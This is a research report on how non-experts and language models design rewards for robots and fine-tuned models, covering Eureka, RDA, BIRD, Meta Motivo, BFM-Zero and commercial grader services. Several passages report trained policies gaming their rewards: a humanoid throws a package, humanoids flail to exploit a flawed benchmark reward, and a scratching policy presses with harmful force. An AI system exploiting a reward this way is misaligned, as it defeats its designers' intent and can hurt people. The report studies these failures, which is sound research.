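More recent studies have tested people with little technical knowledge. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people to teach a simulated racing car to drive. Of these, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Half the participants only demonstrated the driving with a game controller, while the others could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into the structure of a policy, such as which measurements the steering should depend on. Training on the demonstrations then set the numerical values within that structure.

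Both groups' cars were about equally fast on the track where they had learned, with average scores of 51 and 50. On unfamiliar tracks, the cars that had learned from instructions scored about 8 points higher, and their teachers had supplied 44% less demonstration data. These teachers took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for demonstrations alone, but the difference was not significant. Their expectations for how their cars would do on new tracks were no higher than the other group's, so they couldn't tell how well their teaching had worked.

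A car that learns this way can't follow an instruction to drive faster than its teacher. If someone types "go fast" but drives slowly, the program treats that slow speed as fast. With a reward, the car could have learned to outdo its teacher.

Other studies let people correct a robot while it works. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 12 people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections during a one-hour session, and a program updated the robot's reward after each one. In *QuickLAP* (2025), non-experts corrected a simulated car by speaking or writing to it and using a steering wheel. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people with almost no experience of controlling a robot arm took control of a real one when it made mistakes. The robot they used later in the session was not trained on their corrections, because the researchers had already trained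 it on an expert's to save time and keep conditions equal.

The time people spent was modest:

| Study | Participants | Feedback | Time or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | 20 non-experts | Ratings or comparisons of clips | 30 minutes per method |
| Bobu and colleagues | 12 people with a technical background | Feature traces | 10 per feature |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people with moderate robot experience | Demonstrations on a real arm | 3 per task, about 16 seconds each |
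| Zhu and colleagues | 34 people, mostly without AI experience | Demonstrations, with or without instructions | 28 to 36 minutes |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 people, five new to robots | Typed corrections | One-hour session |
| *BlenDAgger* | 14 non-experts | Taking control of a real arm | Two-hour session |

In all these studies, the researchers chose the task, and in several they also told participants what result to aim for. The people who typed corrections, for example, saw the robot's current path beside the ideal one and had to make the current path match the ideal. This gives researchers a correct answer to measure against, but an owner would first have to work out what they want and notice that the robot isn't doing it. Experts also prepared the robot, the software and the practice session.

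*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that comes closer to an owner's situation. Nurses, doctors, relatives and others who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms in a realistic home. They will have no background in robotics or computer science and no live help from a robotics expert. Software will comment on their plans and let them watch what the robot has learned, on the real arms or in augmented reality. On the final visit, they will choose the tasks themselves. The researchers published the plan in August 2026, before they had any results.

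## Language models that write the reward

An owner who can't write a reward function can usually describe what the robot should do. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to turn these descriptions into reward functions written as program code. The models can also revise a reward after a program has trained a policy on it, which replaces much of the trial and error that practitioners otherwise do by hand.

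### From a sentence to a reward

Most of these methods repeat the same steps:

1. A person describes the task in a sentence or two. A program adds information about the simulator, often its source code.
2. A language model writes several candidate rewards.
3. The program checks that each candidate runs and then trains a policy on it.
4. A numerical score, another model or a person judges the policies.
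5. The program keeps the best reward, and the language model writes new versions of it using a report on the training. The process then returns to step 3.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks. After a million environment steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded in 89% of tests and the worst in none. The program kept the best reward and showed the model how the values of that reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training.

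*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the two methods that started this line of work. It had GPT-4 write 16 rewards in each of five rounds and repeated the search five times, producing 400 candidate rewards per task. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by reinforcement learning researchers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the settings for them. However, Eureka chose its rewards using the same measure of success used in the final comparison.

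Eureka did better still when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are not as good at combining them into a reward. P25's reward in the Hungry-Thirsty task fits this description, since it rated every state sensibly but the agent trained on it never ate.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the other early method, gives the user a larger role. An expert first writes a compact description of the simulator. The user then types an instruction, watches a video of the trained policy and comments on it. When instructed to lie down, a four-legged robot lay the wrong way up, and a comment about its torso corrected this. Xie and colleagues write that people with no expertise in programming or reinforcement learning can take part in this way, but in their experiments they gave the feedback themselves.

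### A score or a judge

Eureka can only search if a program can measure success. If M(r) is again the task metric that a policy reaches after training on reward r, the search looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[M(r)\big]$$

Somebody has to write the measure M, which is easy when the task is to press a button, because the button is either pressed or not. It is much harder for an instruction such as "push the package gently", where M can be as difficult to write as the reward.

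*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a model that can interpret images. Its method, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. The model uses videos of each policy to rate every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong.

In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid should walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. An early RDA policy leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The model noticed this and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package depended on the hand with the weaker contact:

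$$r_{\text{push}} = \text{forward motion} \times \min(\text{left contact}, \text{right contact})$$

This term falls to zero if either hand loses contact. Over five rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The success rate had reached 100% near the start, so a search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve.

GPT-4.1 rated how well each method's policies followed instructions. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70, Eureka's averaged 0.47, and policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards averaged 0.25. Eureka's success rate, however, was slightly higher than RDA's 42%. On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the ratings were much closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. Because GPT-5 had guided RDA's search, RDA's higher ratings may partly reflect similarities in how vision models judge.

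### Six methods under one budget

Papers on automated reward design use different language models, simulators and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers built a common test program, BIRD, and used it to compare six published methods. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm), Assistax (a robot that helps a patient) and HumanoidBench.

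Five of the six methods trained the same number of policies. Of these, REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines promising ones within each group, did best on every collection of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the others consistently beat another. The sixth method, CARD, used about a tenth as many training steps and did worse, but by less than the researchers had expected.

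They also tested 30 design choices by switching them on in three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

With 30 comparisons, one of the apparent benefits could have arisen by chance. Adding advice on reward engineering to the prompt was one of the 26 choices that had no clear benefit. This advice is the closest thing in the experiment to the expertise that Peng and colleagues say a user needs, and it apparently did little to help a recent language model.

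The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from RDA, tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, and ended with ERA-U, which adds five design choices to RDA. For example, the model writes out the purpose of a reward before coding it, and the judge receives numerical measurements as well as video. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own measure instead of the judge's rating.

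ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development. Of the 20 tasks on which the methods differed, ERA-S led on nine, ERA-U led on three, and the two tied for the lead on one. An older method led on the other seven. ERA-U has no access to the benchmark's score during a search, but the researchers did use that score to choose its configuration.

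ERA-S depends on expert work. On three of the four collections, ERA-S and the other methods that used a score took the benchmark's own reward as their guide, and experts had written that reward. An owner who had such a reward could train on it directly, so ERA-U's second place is more relevant to someone who has only a description of the task.

### The price of a search

A full search in these experiments trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight. The paper illustrates the count with slightly different numbers: 5 rounds × 10 candidates × 1 million steps = 50 million steps. Other searches are much larger:

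| Search | Rounds × candidates | Steps per policy | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, most tasks | 5 × 8 | 1 million | 40 million |
| BIRD, illustration | 5 × 10 | 1 million | 50 million |
| RDA, humanoid tasks | 5 × 8 | 10 million | 400 million |
| BIRD, Assistax | 5 × 8 | 20 million | 800 million |
| RDA, robot arm tasks | 5 × 4 | 50 million | 1 billion |

These counts assume one training run per candidate, and three runs each would triple the totals.

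Dividing the BIRD experiments' total computing time by the number of searches gives about five hours per search on eight processor cores for Meta-World. On one H200 graphics processor, a search took about seven and a half hours for Assistax and a day for HumanoidBench. Each search also used roughly 130 language model calls and 1.5 million tokens (pieces of text). The searches run unattended, but the method needs a simulator because 40 million steps on a physical robot taking 20 steps a second would require 23 days of nonstop operation.

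More rounds of revision don't always help. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test, Eureka had 16 candidate rewards for each of ten Meta-World tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which included picking up an object and inserting a peg.

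### High scores and strange walks

Two of the BIRD paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural it looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the rank correlation between them.

| Task collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
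|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. The raters gave higher scores than the benchmark on Assistax and lower scores on HumanoidBench. In Assistax, the robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether its tool was touching the right place.

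Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the humanoids flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The benchmark's hand-written reward was therefore flawed, and the automated search had exploited the flaw.

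A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward. At one point, it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so an attentive owner could miss this too. Someone has to know that force matters and have the program measure it.

The sample was small and unusual, with only two raters, both of whom knew the project well. They agreed closely on completion (0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54), and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. Still, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, so differences in taste can explain little of that result. Such failures were less common overall. Of the 75 clips the raters considered largely successful, 11 (15%) looked very unnatural.

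Eureka's developers had already seen a milder version of the problem in 2023. They revised a humanoid's running reward using a person's typed comments instead of a score. The resulting policy ran slightly slower than the one Eureka found by maximising the score, but a large majority of 20 outside users preferred it.

A vision model can't yet replace the human check. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The model may sometimes have been right to mark down odd behaviour that the benchmark rewarded, but the human raters marked it down too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns that a search guided by such a model may stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

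Vision models can also rate robots too highly. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) had three of them rate a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to trot. One policy received an average of 3.94 out of 5, although it scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, smoothness and leg coordination.

ROOT stores every attempt together with a vision model's comments, so that the language model can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. Removing the stored attempts reduced average accuracy on three unusual gaits from 51% to 11%, and removing the visual comments as well reduced it to 2%. Human raters preferred ROOT's policies to those of other methods in 51% (practically a tie) to 63% of pairs, depending on the gait.

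### Retuning an old reward

These searches write a reward from nothing, while someone repairing a system usually has an old one. Game developers face this situation when they change a track or the physics of a game and the old reward weights no longer suit it. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, had OpenAI's o3 model adjust only the weights of four features in a reward: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. After each training run, the model received a text summary of all earlier weights and results. A human expert did the same job with the same information, and neither saw the car drive. The table shows how often the car completed its lap:

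| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 74% | 14% |
| 2 | 62% | 66% |
| 3 | 72% | 87% |
| 4 | 77% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 26% |

The expert got the better result, and could have kept the weights from the fourth round. The model needed less trial and error to get a usable car. But the experiment covered only one expert and one racetrack, and the game wasn't changed before the weights were tuned, so it is indirect evidence about repairs. People had also chosen the four features and the measures of success.

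### What people still have to supply

Describing a task accurately is harder than it seems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should hold a cube at a target height for two seconds. The sample description says to lift the cube and hold it at the green marker, but omits the two seconds. A language model given only this description would have no reason to reward holding the cube for that long. The researchers also report finding inaccurate task descriptions in their own work.

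Some descriptions require knowledge of the task. Sadikoglu and colleagues specified a trot as a two-beat gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together. A riding instructor could have written that without knowing any reinforcement learning, but many robot owners could not.

Someone must also notice and describe what is wrong with a policy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this feedback adds in a realistic racing game. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and the search had no score for success. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the program trained cars on five of them. GPT-4.1 then picked the best car, and a person watched it and commented.

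The researchers ran this search ten times with human comments, and all ten final cars stayed within set limits for collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of ten did. Three of the ten cars from the runs with human comments also finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman racing system with a reward that experts had refined over time. One of the researchers gave all the human comments, so it isn't clear whether an ordinary player's comments would work as well.

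Choosing the best car needed less human help than explaining its faults. GPT-4.1 agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as those people agreed with one another (79%). When it had only video and no numerical records of the race, its agreement fell to 63%.

The search also took far more computing than the BIRD experiments. Fully training a car takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers trained each candidate for only a fifth of that time, but 20 candidates at two days each would still occupy one such set of machines for 40 days before the final training.

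The program dropped half of the rewards before training, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score Muslimani and colleagues developed to compare a reward with people's preferences. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict which cars would do better, but each search collected at most 40, so the filter probably helped little.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes how to design a reward without running any policies. Language models first discuss which features the reward should contain, and a program then fits the reward to preferences from a person or a model. This automates the choice of features, which Muslimani and colleagues' program left to a person. The resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than those a language model wrote directly from the same description.

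Feedback also has to be specific. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model revised rewards for a system that generates game content. Specific feedback clearly improved the results in several rounds, while generic feedback hardly changed them. An owner who can only say that the robot "looks wrong" may get little from another round of training.

### Lay people and model-written rewards

Recent studies have involved lay people in parts of this process. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants watched policies trained on two kinds of model-written reward and rated how well each matched a description. The study took them about 14 minutes. They did not describe the task or revise a reward.

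In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), 21 people, more than half of them unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, judged whether an agent gathering apples among others behaved "respectfully". No benchmark has a score for respect, so people's own judgements are most needed for goals like this.

The 12 participants in *MyoInteract* (2026), eight of them new to reinforcement learning, came closer to running a whole project. In a workshop, they used sliders and menus to define a task for a simulated human body, then trained the body to do it and checked the results. They found the set-up fairly easy, and one said it didn't require much background knowledge. This suggests that a good interface can remove some of the technical work even without a language model to write the reward, though only for tasks and settings its developers have prepared.

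None of these participants had to deal with the failed candidates that a search produces. In a simulator, a failed policy wastes only computing time. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people typed corrections to a robot arm's reward but saw the results only in simulation, because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically.

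## Controllers that accept a new reward without retraining

The searches in the last section train a new policy for every candidate reward. The alternative is to train one controller in advance for a wide range of rewards, so that a new reward selects a behaviour without retraining.

This approach grew out of successor features, which predict the discounted total of each feature, such as distance covered or time spent upright, that a policy will accumulate from a given state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that successor features separate the environment's dynamics from the reward, so if a reward is a weighted sum of the features, a program can calculate a policy's return from the weights and the predictions alone.

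### Two maps and a task vector

With successor features, someone has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that learns them from experience, before anyone has specified a reward. It trains two neural networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The forward map F(s, a, z) represents where the system will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy numbered z. The backward map B(s′) represents the ways of reaching state s′. Training adjusts both until their product predicts future visits:

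$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}$$

M is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data recorded in s′. The "number" z is itself a list of d numbers, the task vector. When a user supplies a reward r, a program applies it to n stored states and averages their backward features, weighted by the reward:

$$z_r = \frac{r(s_1)\,B(s_1) + r(s_2)\,B(s_2) + \dots + r(s_n)\,B(s_n)}{n}$$

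The policy then takes whichever action has the highest score:

$$\pi_{z}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The score is the expected return. A return is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward, and replacing the visits with the product of the two maps gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$$

When z = z_r, the policy always takes the best action given how it will behave afterwards, and any policy that does this is optimal.

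Touati and Ollivier proved that exact maps give an optimal policy for every bounded reward. In a finite world, exact maps exist if d is larger than the number of state-action pairs, but a robot has far too many pairs for that. If the maps are off by ε on average, the return falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 150ε, and the return cannot exceed 50. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/3, and only experiments can show how well a robot's controller works.

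A short task vector also loses information, so the method treats any reward that is uncorrelated with the backward features as zero. The training is not entirely free of rewards either, since it uses random task vectors that each stand for some reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free" for this reason. The maps and the policies also depend on each other, so they all shift during training. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version that learns the maps only for the behaviour that produced the data and derives the policies from those maps.

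### The cup robot with a task vector

The cup robot from the start of the report needs only three states: hand empty, cup in hand, and cup delivered, which ends the episode. With so few states, the backward features can simply mark each one, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The forward map then lists the discounted visits to each state, and the task vector lists the three rewards. (If the stored data contain each state equally often, the averaging divides the rewards by three and the forward map multiplies the visits by three, so the example leaves out both.)

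A reward of 10 for delivery gives the task vector (0, 0, 10). Adding 1 for every step of holding gives (0, 1, 10). If γ is 0.99 and the robot has the cup in its hand, its two actions score as follows:

| Task vector | Action | Future visits: empty, in hand, delivered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10) | Deliver | 0, 0, 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 10) | Hold | 0, 1, 0.99 | 9.9 |
| (0, 1, 10) | Deliver | 0, 0, 1 | 10 |
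| (0, 1, 10) | Hold | 0, 100, 0 | 100 |

The visits after "hold" differ because the policy's later actions depend on the task vector. The policy delivers the cup one step later with the first vector and never delivers it with the second. Switching between these behaviours takes no training, but the invalid reward still leads to the wrong one.

The task vector depends on the stored states as well as the formula. Suppose Alice, whose robot drove into lava, adds a penalty of 100 for lava. If the robot's stored experience contains only dirt and grass, no state in the average receives the penalty, and the task vector does not change.

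### Twelve seconds instead of 30 million steps

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used this method to build Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated human body. Pre-training took 30 million environment steps, about 12 days of movement at 30 steps per second, and used 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people walking, dancing and doing housework. An additional network compared the controller's movements with the recordings, and training favoured policies that moved like the people in them. Without the recordings, the same method scored a tenth as much as policies trained for each task, and the body learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing.

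Given a new reward, the program took about seven seconds to apply it to stored states, three to calculate the task vector and two to run the resulting policy for 300 steps. For comparison, the researchers used a standard algorithm, TD3, to train a separate policy from scratch for each of 45 rewards. Each TD3 run took 30 million environment steps, the same number as pre-training, so pre-training saved steps from the second reward onwards. TD3 took at least 1.35 billion steps for all 45 rewards.

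Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's score on average, and a larger version reached 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because the researchers used its best result from five runs and Meta Motivo's average over five. The smaller model's results varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Rewards tested | Share of TD3's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Walking and running | 8 | 87% |
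| Sitting, lying and other ground poses | 6 | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues say the controller struggles with tasks far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground. An owner who wants something unusual may still have to train a policy for it.

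Human observers judged Meta Motivo more favorably than its scores suggest. Fifty people watched videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 and judged that they succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The rewards specified a speed or a hand height but little about how to move, so TD3 could earn them with unnatural movements. Meta Motivo had picked up human habits of movement from the recordings. This helps someone who writes an incomplete reward, but only with the style of movement, because recordings of people walking don't show whether an owner wants a cup delivered.

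Some details of a reward may have no effect, or an unexpected one. Many of the 45 rewards penalised forceful actions, a common way to prevent jerky movement, but the penalty had no effect on Meta Motivo because the backward map takes only states as input. The program also multiplied each term in the average by $e^{10r}$, because this worked better than the plain formula. A state with a reward of 1 then counts about 300 times as much as one with 0.5, instead of twice as much. Doubling every reward, which does not change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, can therefore change the task vector's direction and the resulting behaviour. A user would have to know to keep rewards between 0 and 1.

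### One model on a real humanoid

Meta Motivo exists only in simulation. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Training used 192 million simulated steps, equal to about 44 days of movement, and 2.4 hours of motion recordings. With a single model and no further training, the robot walked in different directions, sat, crouched and raised its arms in response to different rewards. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised.

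The researchers described these hardware results but did not score them. They did measure how closely the robot followed six recorded motions, and its error was about 40% larger than in simulation.

Pre-training still required reward design. Li and colleagues added six penalties, for problems such as slipping feet and joints near their limits, with weights from 0.1 to 10. Without these penalties, the simulation results were similar and sometimes better, but the real robot became highly unstable. Specialists who knew the hardware had to discover this, but later users of the controller don't have to repeat their work.

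Choosing the stored states also requires judgement. BFM-Zero calculates a task vector from 400,000 of them, drawn at random, so the same reward can produce different policies. For a reward that asked the robot to stand still, a few draws gave very poor results. In further tests, rewards for ordinary walking worked better with states from the motion recordings, while rewards for crouching and turning worked better with states from the robot's own practice. An owner whose robot falls over may rewrite a good reward when a new sample would have solved the problem.

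### What the owner still has to provide

These controllers largely avoid the expense of retraining, at least for movements like those in the recordings. The retraining project in the earlier example needed 60 runs. At Meta Motivo's speed, 60 attempts would take 12 minutes. Someone else has already paid for the pre-training, so an owner can try a reward, watch the result and change it.

These controllers reduce the need for expertise less than the need for retraining. One of BFM-Zero's standing rewards requires the pelvis to be above 60 centimetres and the velocity to be zero, and one of its arm-raising rewards requires the wrists to be between 60 and 80 centimetres high. An owner would have to think of such quantities and find reasonable values, or have a language model write the code. Li and colleagues say that rewards make the controller intuitive for human users, but they did not test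 this with users.

An owner can provide a goal or an example instead of numbers. For a goal, the task vector is the backward features of the desired pose, B(s). For an example, the program averages the backward features over the frames of a recording. To follow a motion closely, it calculates a new vector at every step. Meta Motivo followed 83% of motions it had not seen in training but reached only 48% of 50 target poses (66% for the larger version). Someone still has to record the motion or pose a digital body.

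*Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero's backward map receives only data on the robot's own joints and body movements, so no reward about a cube, a door or a contact force can reach the policy. *BeJEPA* (2026) adds that BFM-Zero's learned goals leave out the robot's position in the world and the direction it faces. The household robot's owner could therefore ask it to crouch, but not to go to the kitchen or fetch a glass mug.

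Work from autumn 2026 has begun to remove these limits. *BeJEPA* trains a controller that also learns where the robot is in the world. *I-BFM* (2026) includes objects in the two maps, and its humanoid handled objects in response to rewards in simulation and in the real world. In *P-BFM* (2026), the policy perceives the terrain, so the reward can specify the intended movement and leave the footing to the policy. Each addition lets users express more kinds of rewards, and including objects means they can again write the cup robot's reward.

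### When the robot changes instead of the reward

A new reward changes only the task vector, but if the robot becomes heavier or the floor more slippery, the forward map becomes wrong, because it predicts where actions used to lead. Suppose the cup robot's gripper wears out and starts dropping cups. The forward map still predicts 100 discounted visits to "cup in hand", so the policy will rely on a wrong prediction under any reward that depends on holding the cup. The owner can't fix this by rewriting the reward.

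Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that the forward-backward method fails to produce reasonable policies when the dynamics differ, because policies for different dynamics interfere with one another. They added a network that infers the current dynamics and passes the result to the controller. In settings with changing dynamics, their method achieved up to twice the return of the alternatives.

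To prepare BFM-Zero for moderate changes, Li and colleagues varied friction, the robot's weight distribution and the mass of its parts (by up to 5%) during training. They also gave the policy a short history of its recent observations and actions. The real robot withstood kicks and hard shoves, and stood up again after people pulled it to the ground.

With a 4-kilogram weight on its torso, the robot failed to balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds. The researchers then searched for a better task vector in a simulator, leaving the networks unchanged. With the new vector, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the error by about 29% for a leap on a surface with different friction.

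This repair adjusts only 256 numbers, while retraining adjusts hundreds of millions. But it can bring back part of the owner's original problem, writing a reward. To guide the search for the balancing task, the researchers had to write an extra reward, which paid 1 whenever the right foot was more than 15 centimetres up and touching nothing. The search also has to try out many candidate vectors. In another simulated experiment, Li and colleagues ran 20 rounds with 1,024 candidates each, far more than anyone could try on a physical robot.

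*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports a more efficient search, which improved pre-trained controllers by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes and avoided the early loss of performance that often follows a warm start. A few tens of attempts would be feasible in an owner's kitchen if the robot could measure the reward there.

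## Companies that tune language models with their own graders

A company can now supply its own reward for a language model and have a provider run the training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider further trains an existing model on the customer's prompts. The reward function is a grader, a program or another model that scores each answer, usually from 0 to 1. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, offers this service to developers building AI applications, who don't need to have studied reinforcement learning.

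In the simplest case, each answer gets a single score, so the customer has no discount factor to set and the model can't collect a small bonus forever, as the cup robot did. The customer still has to decide what makes an answer good and how much each part counts toward the score.

### What the providers offer

OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes how to tune a model with a custom grader. The customer writes the grader, uploads one set of prompts for training and another for testing, and starts the job. The service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred good examples.

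OpenAI is closing this service. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. The guide lists only one model for this method, o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 23 October 2026. On that schedule, existing customers would have no model to tune with this method for more than two months before the January deadline. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also listed o4-mini in May 2026, with GPT-5 in private preview.

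AWS also offers reinforcement fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Customers can tune Amazon's own Nova models, and AWS has announced support for two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Tuning the open-weight models requires 100 to 20,000 examples, according to AWS's *Prepare data for open-weight models*.

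Customers of Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, write the training program as well as the reward, and Tinker runs the processors (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar division of work.

| Service | Models | What the customer supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | o4-mini | Grader, training prompts, test prompts | Dozens to a few hundred at first, at most 50,000 |
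| Amazon Bedrock | Nova, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Grading code or instructions for a judge, and prompts | 100 to 20,000 for the open-weight models |
| Tinker | Open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Data, training program and rewards | Up to the customer |

Tinker's first users were AI researchers who already knew how to train models. Thinking Machines Lab has since published ready-made programs for common tasks, but some choices still require technical knowledge. For example, its *What's new* introduces an optional training algorithm that needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times larger than the usual one. A customer who doesn't know what a learning rate is would be safer with a service that sets it automatically.

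### What a run costs

OpenAI charges $100 per hour of training, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. In the guide's example, a six-hour job that includes four hours of training costs $400. If another model does the grading, the customer also pays for the tokens that model reads and writes.

The fine-tuning guide includes a log from a real job of 20 training steps. The step shown took about 12 minutes, and the token counts imply that the judge, GPT-4o, scored 501 answers in that time. At the same pace, the whole job would take about four hours, cost about $406 and produce about 10,000 graded answers. The judge would use about 3.8 million tokens.

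At $400 a run, the 60-run retraining project in the earlier example would cost $24,000. A customer who ran each of the five revisions only once would pay $2,000, but couldn't tell how much of the difference between their results was due to chance.

Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a training price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small model, from July 2026. The answers in OpenAI's log averaged 3,376 tokens, so 10,000 answers would contain about 34 million tokens. Training on them would cost roughly $15, plus separate charges for reading the prompts and generating the answers. This estimate is rough because Qwen3-8B is a different model and would write answers of different lengths. Thinking Machines Lab reported price cuts in October.

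Writing the examples may cost more than the computing. A specialist who needs ten minutes for each reference answer would take about 33 hours to write 200.

### From exact match to rubrics

OpenAI's *Graders* describes several ways to score an answer:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It suits a city's name or a yes-or-no question.
- **Text similarity** measures how closely the wording resembles a reference, so a misspelt name can still earn most of the points.
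- **Code** runs a program the customer has written. The program might check a calculation or whether the answer follows a required format. If the program crashes, the answer scores 0.
- **A model as judge** reads the answer and scores it according to written instructions.
- **A combined grader** puts several scores into one formula, such as an average.

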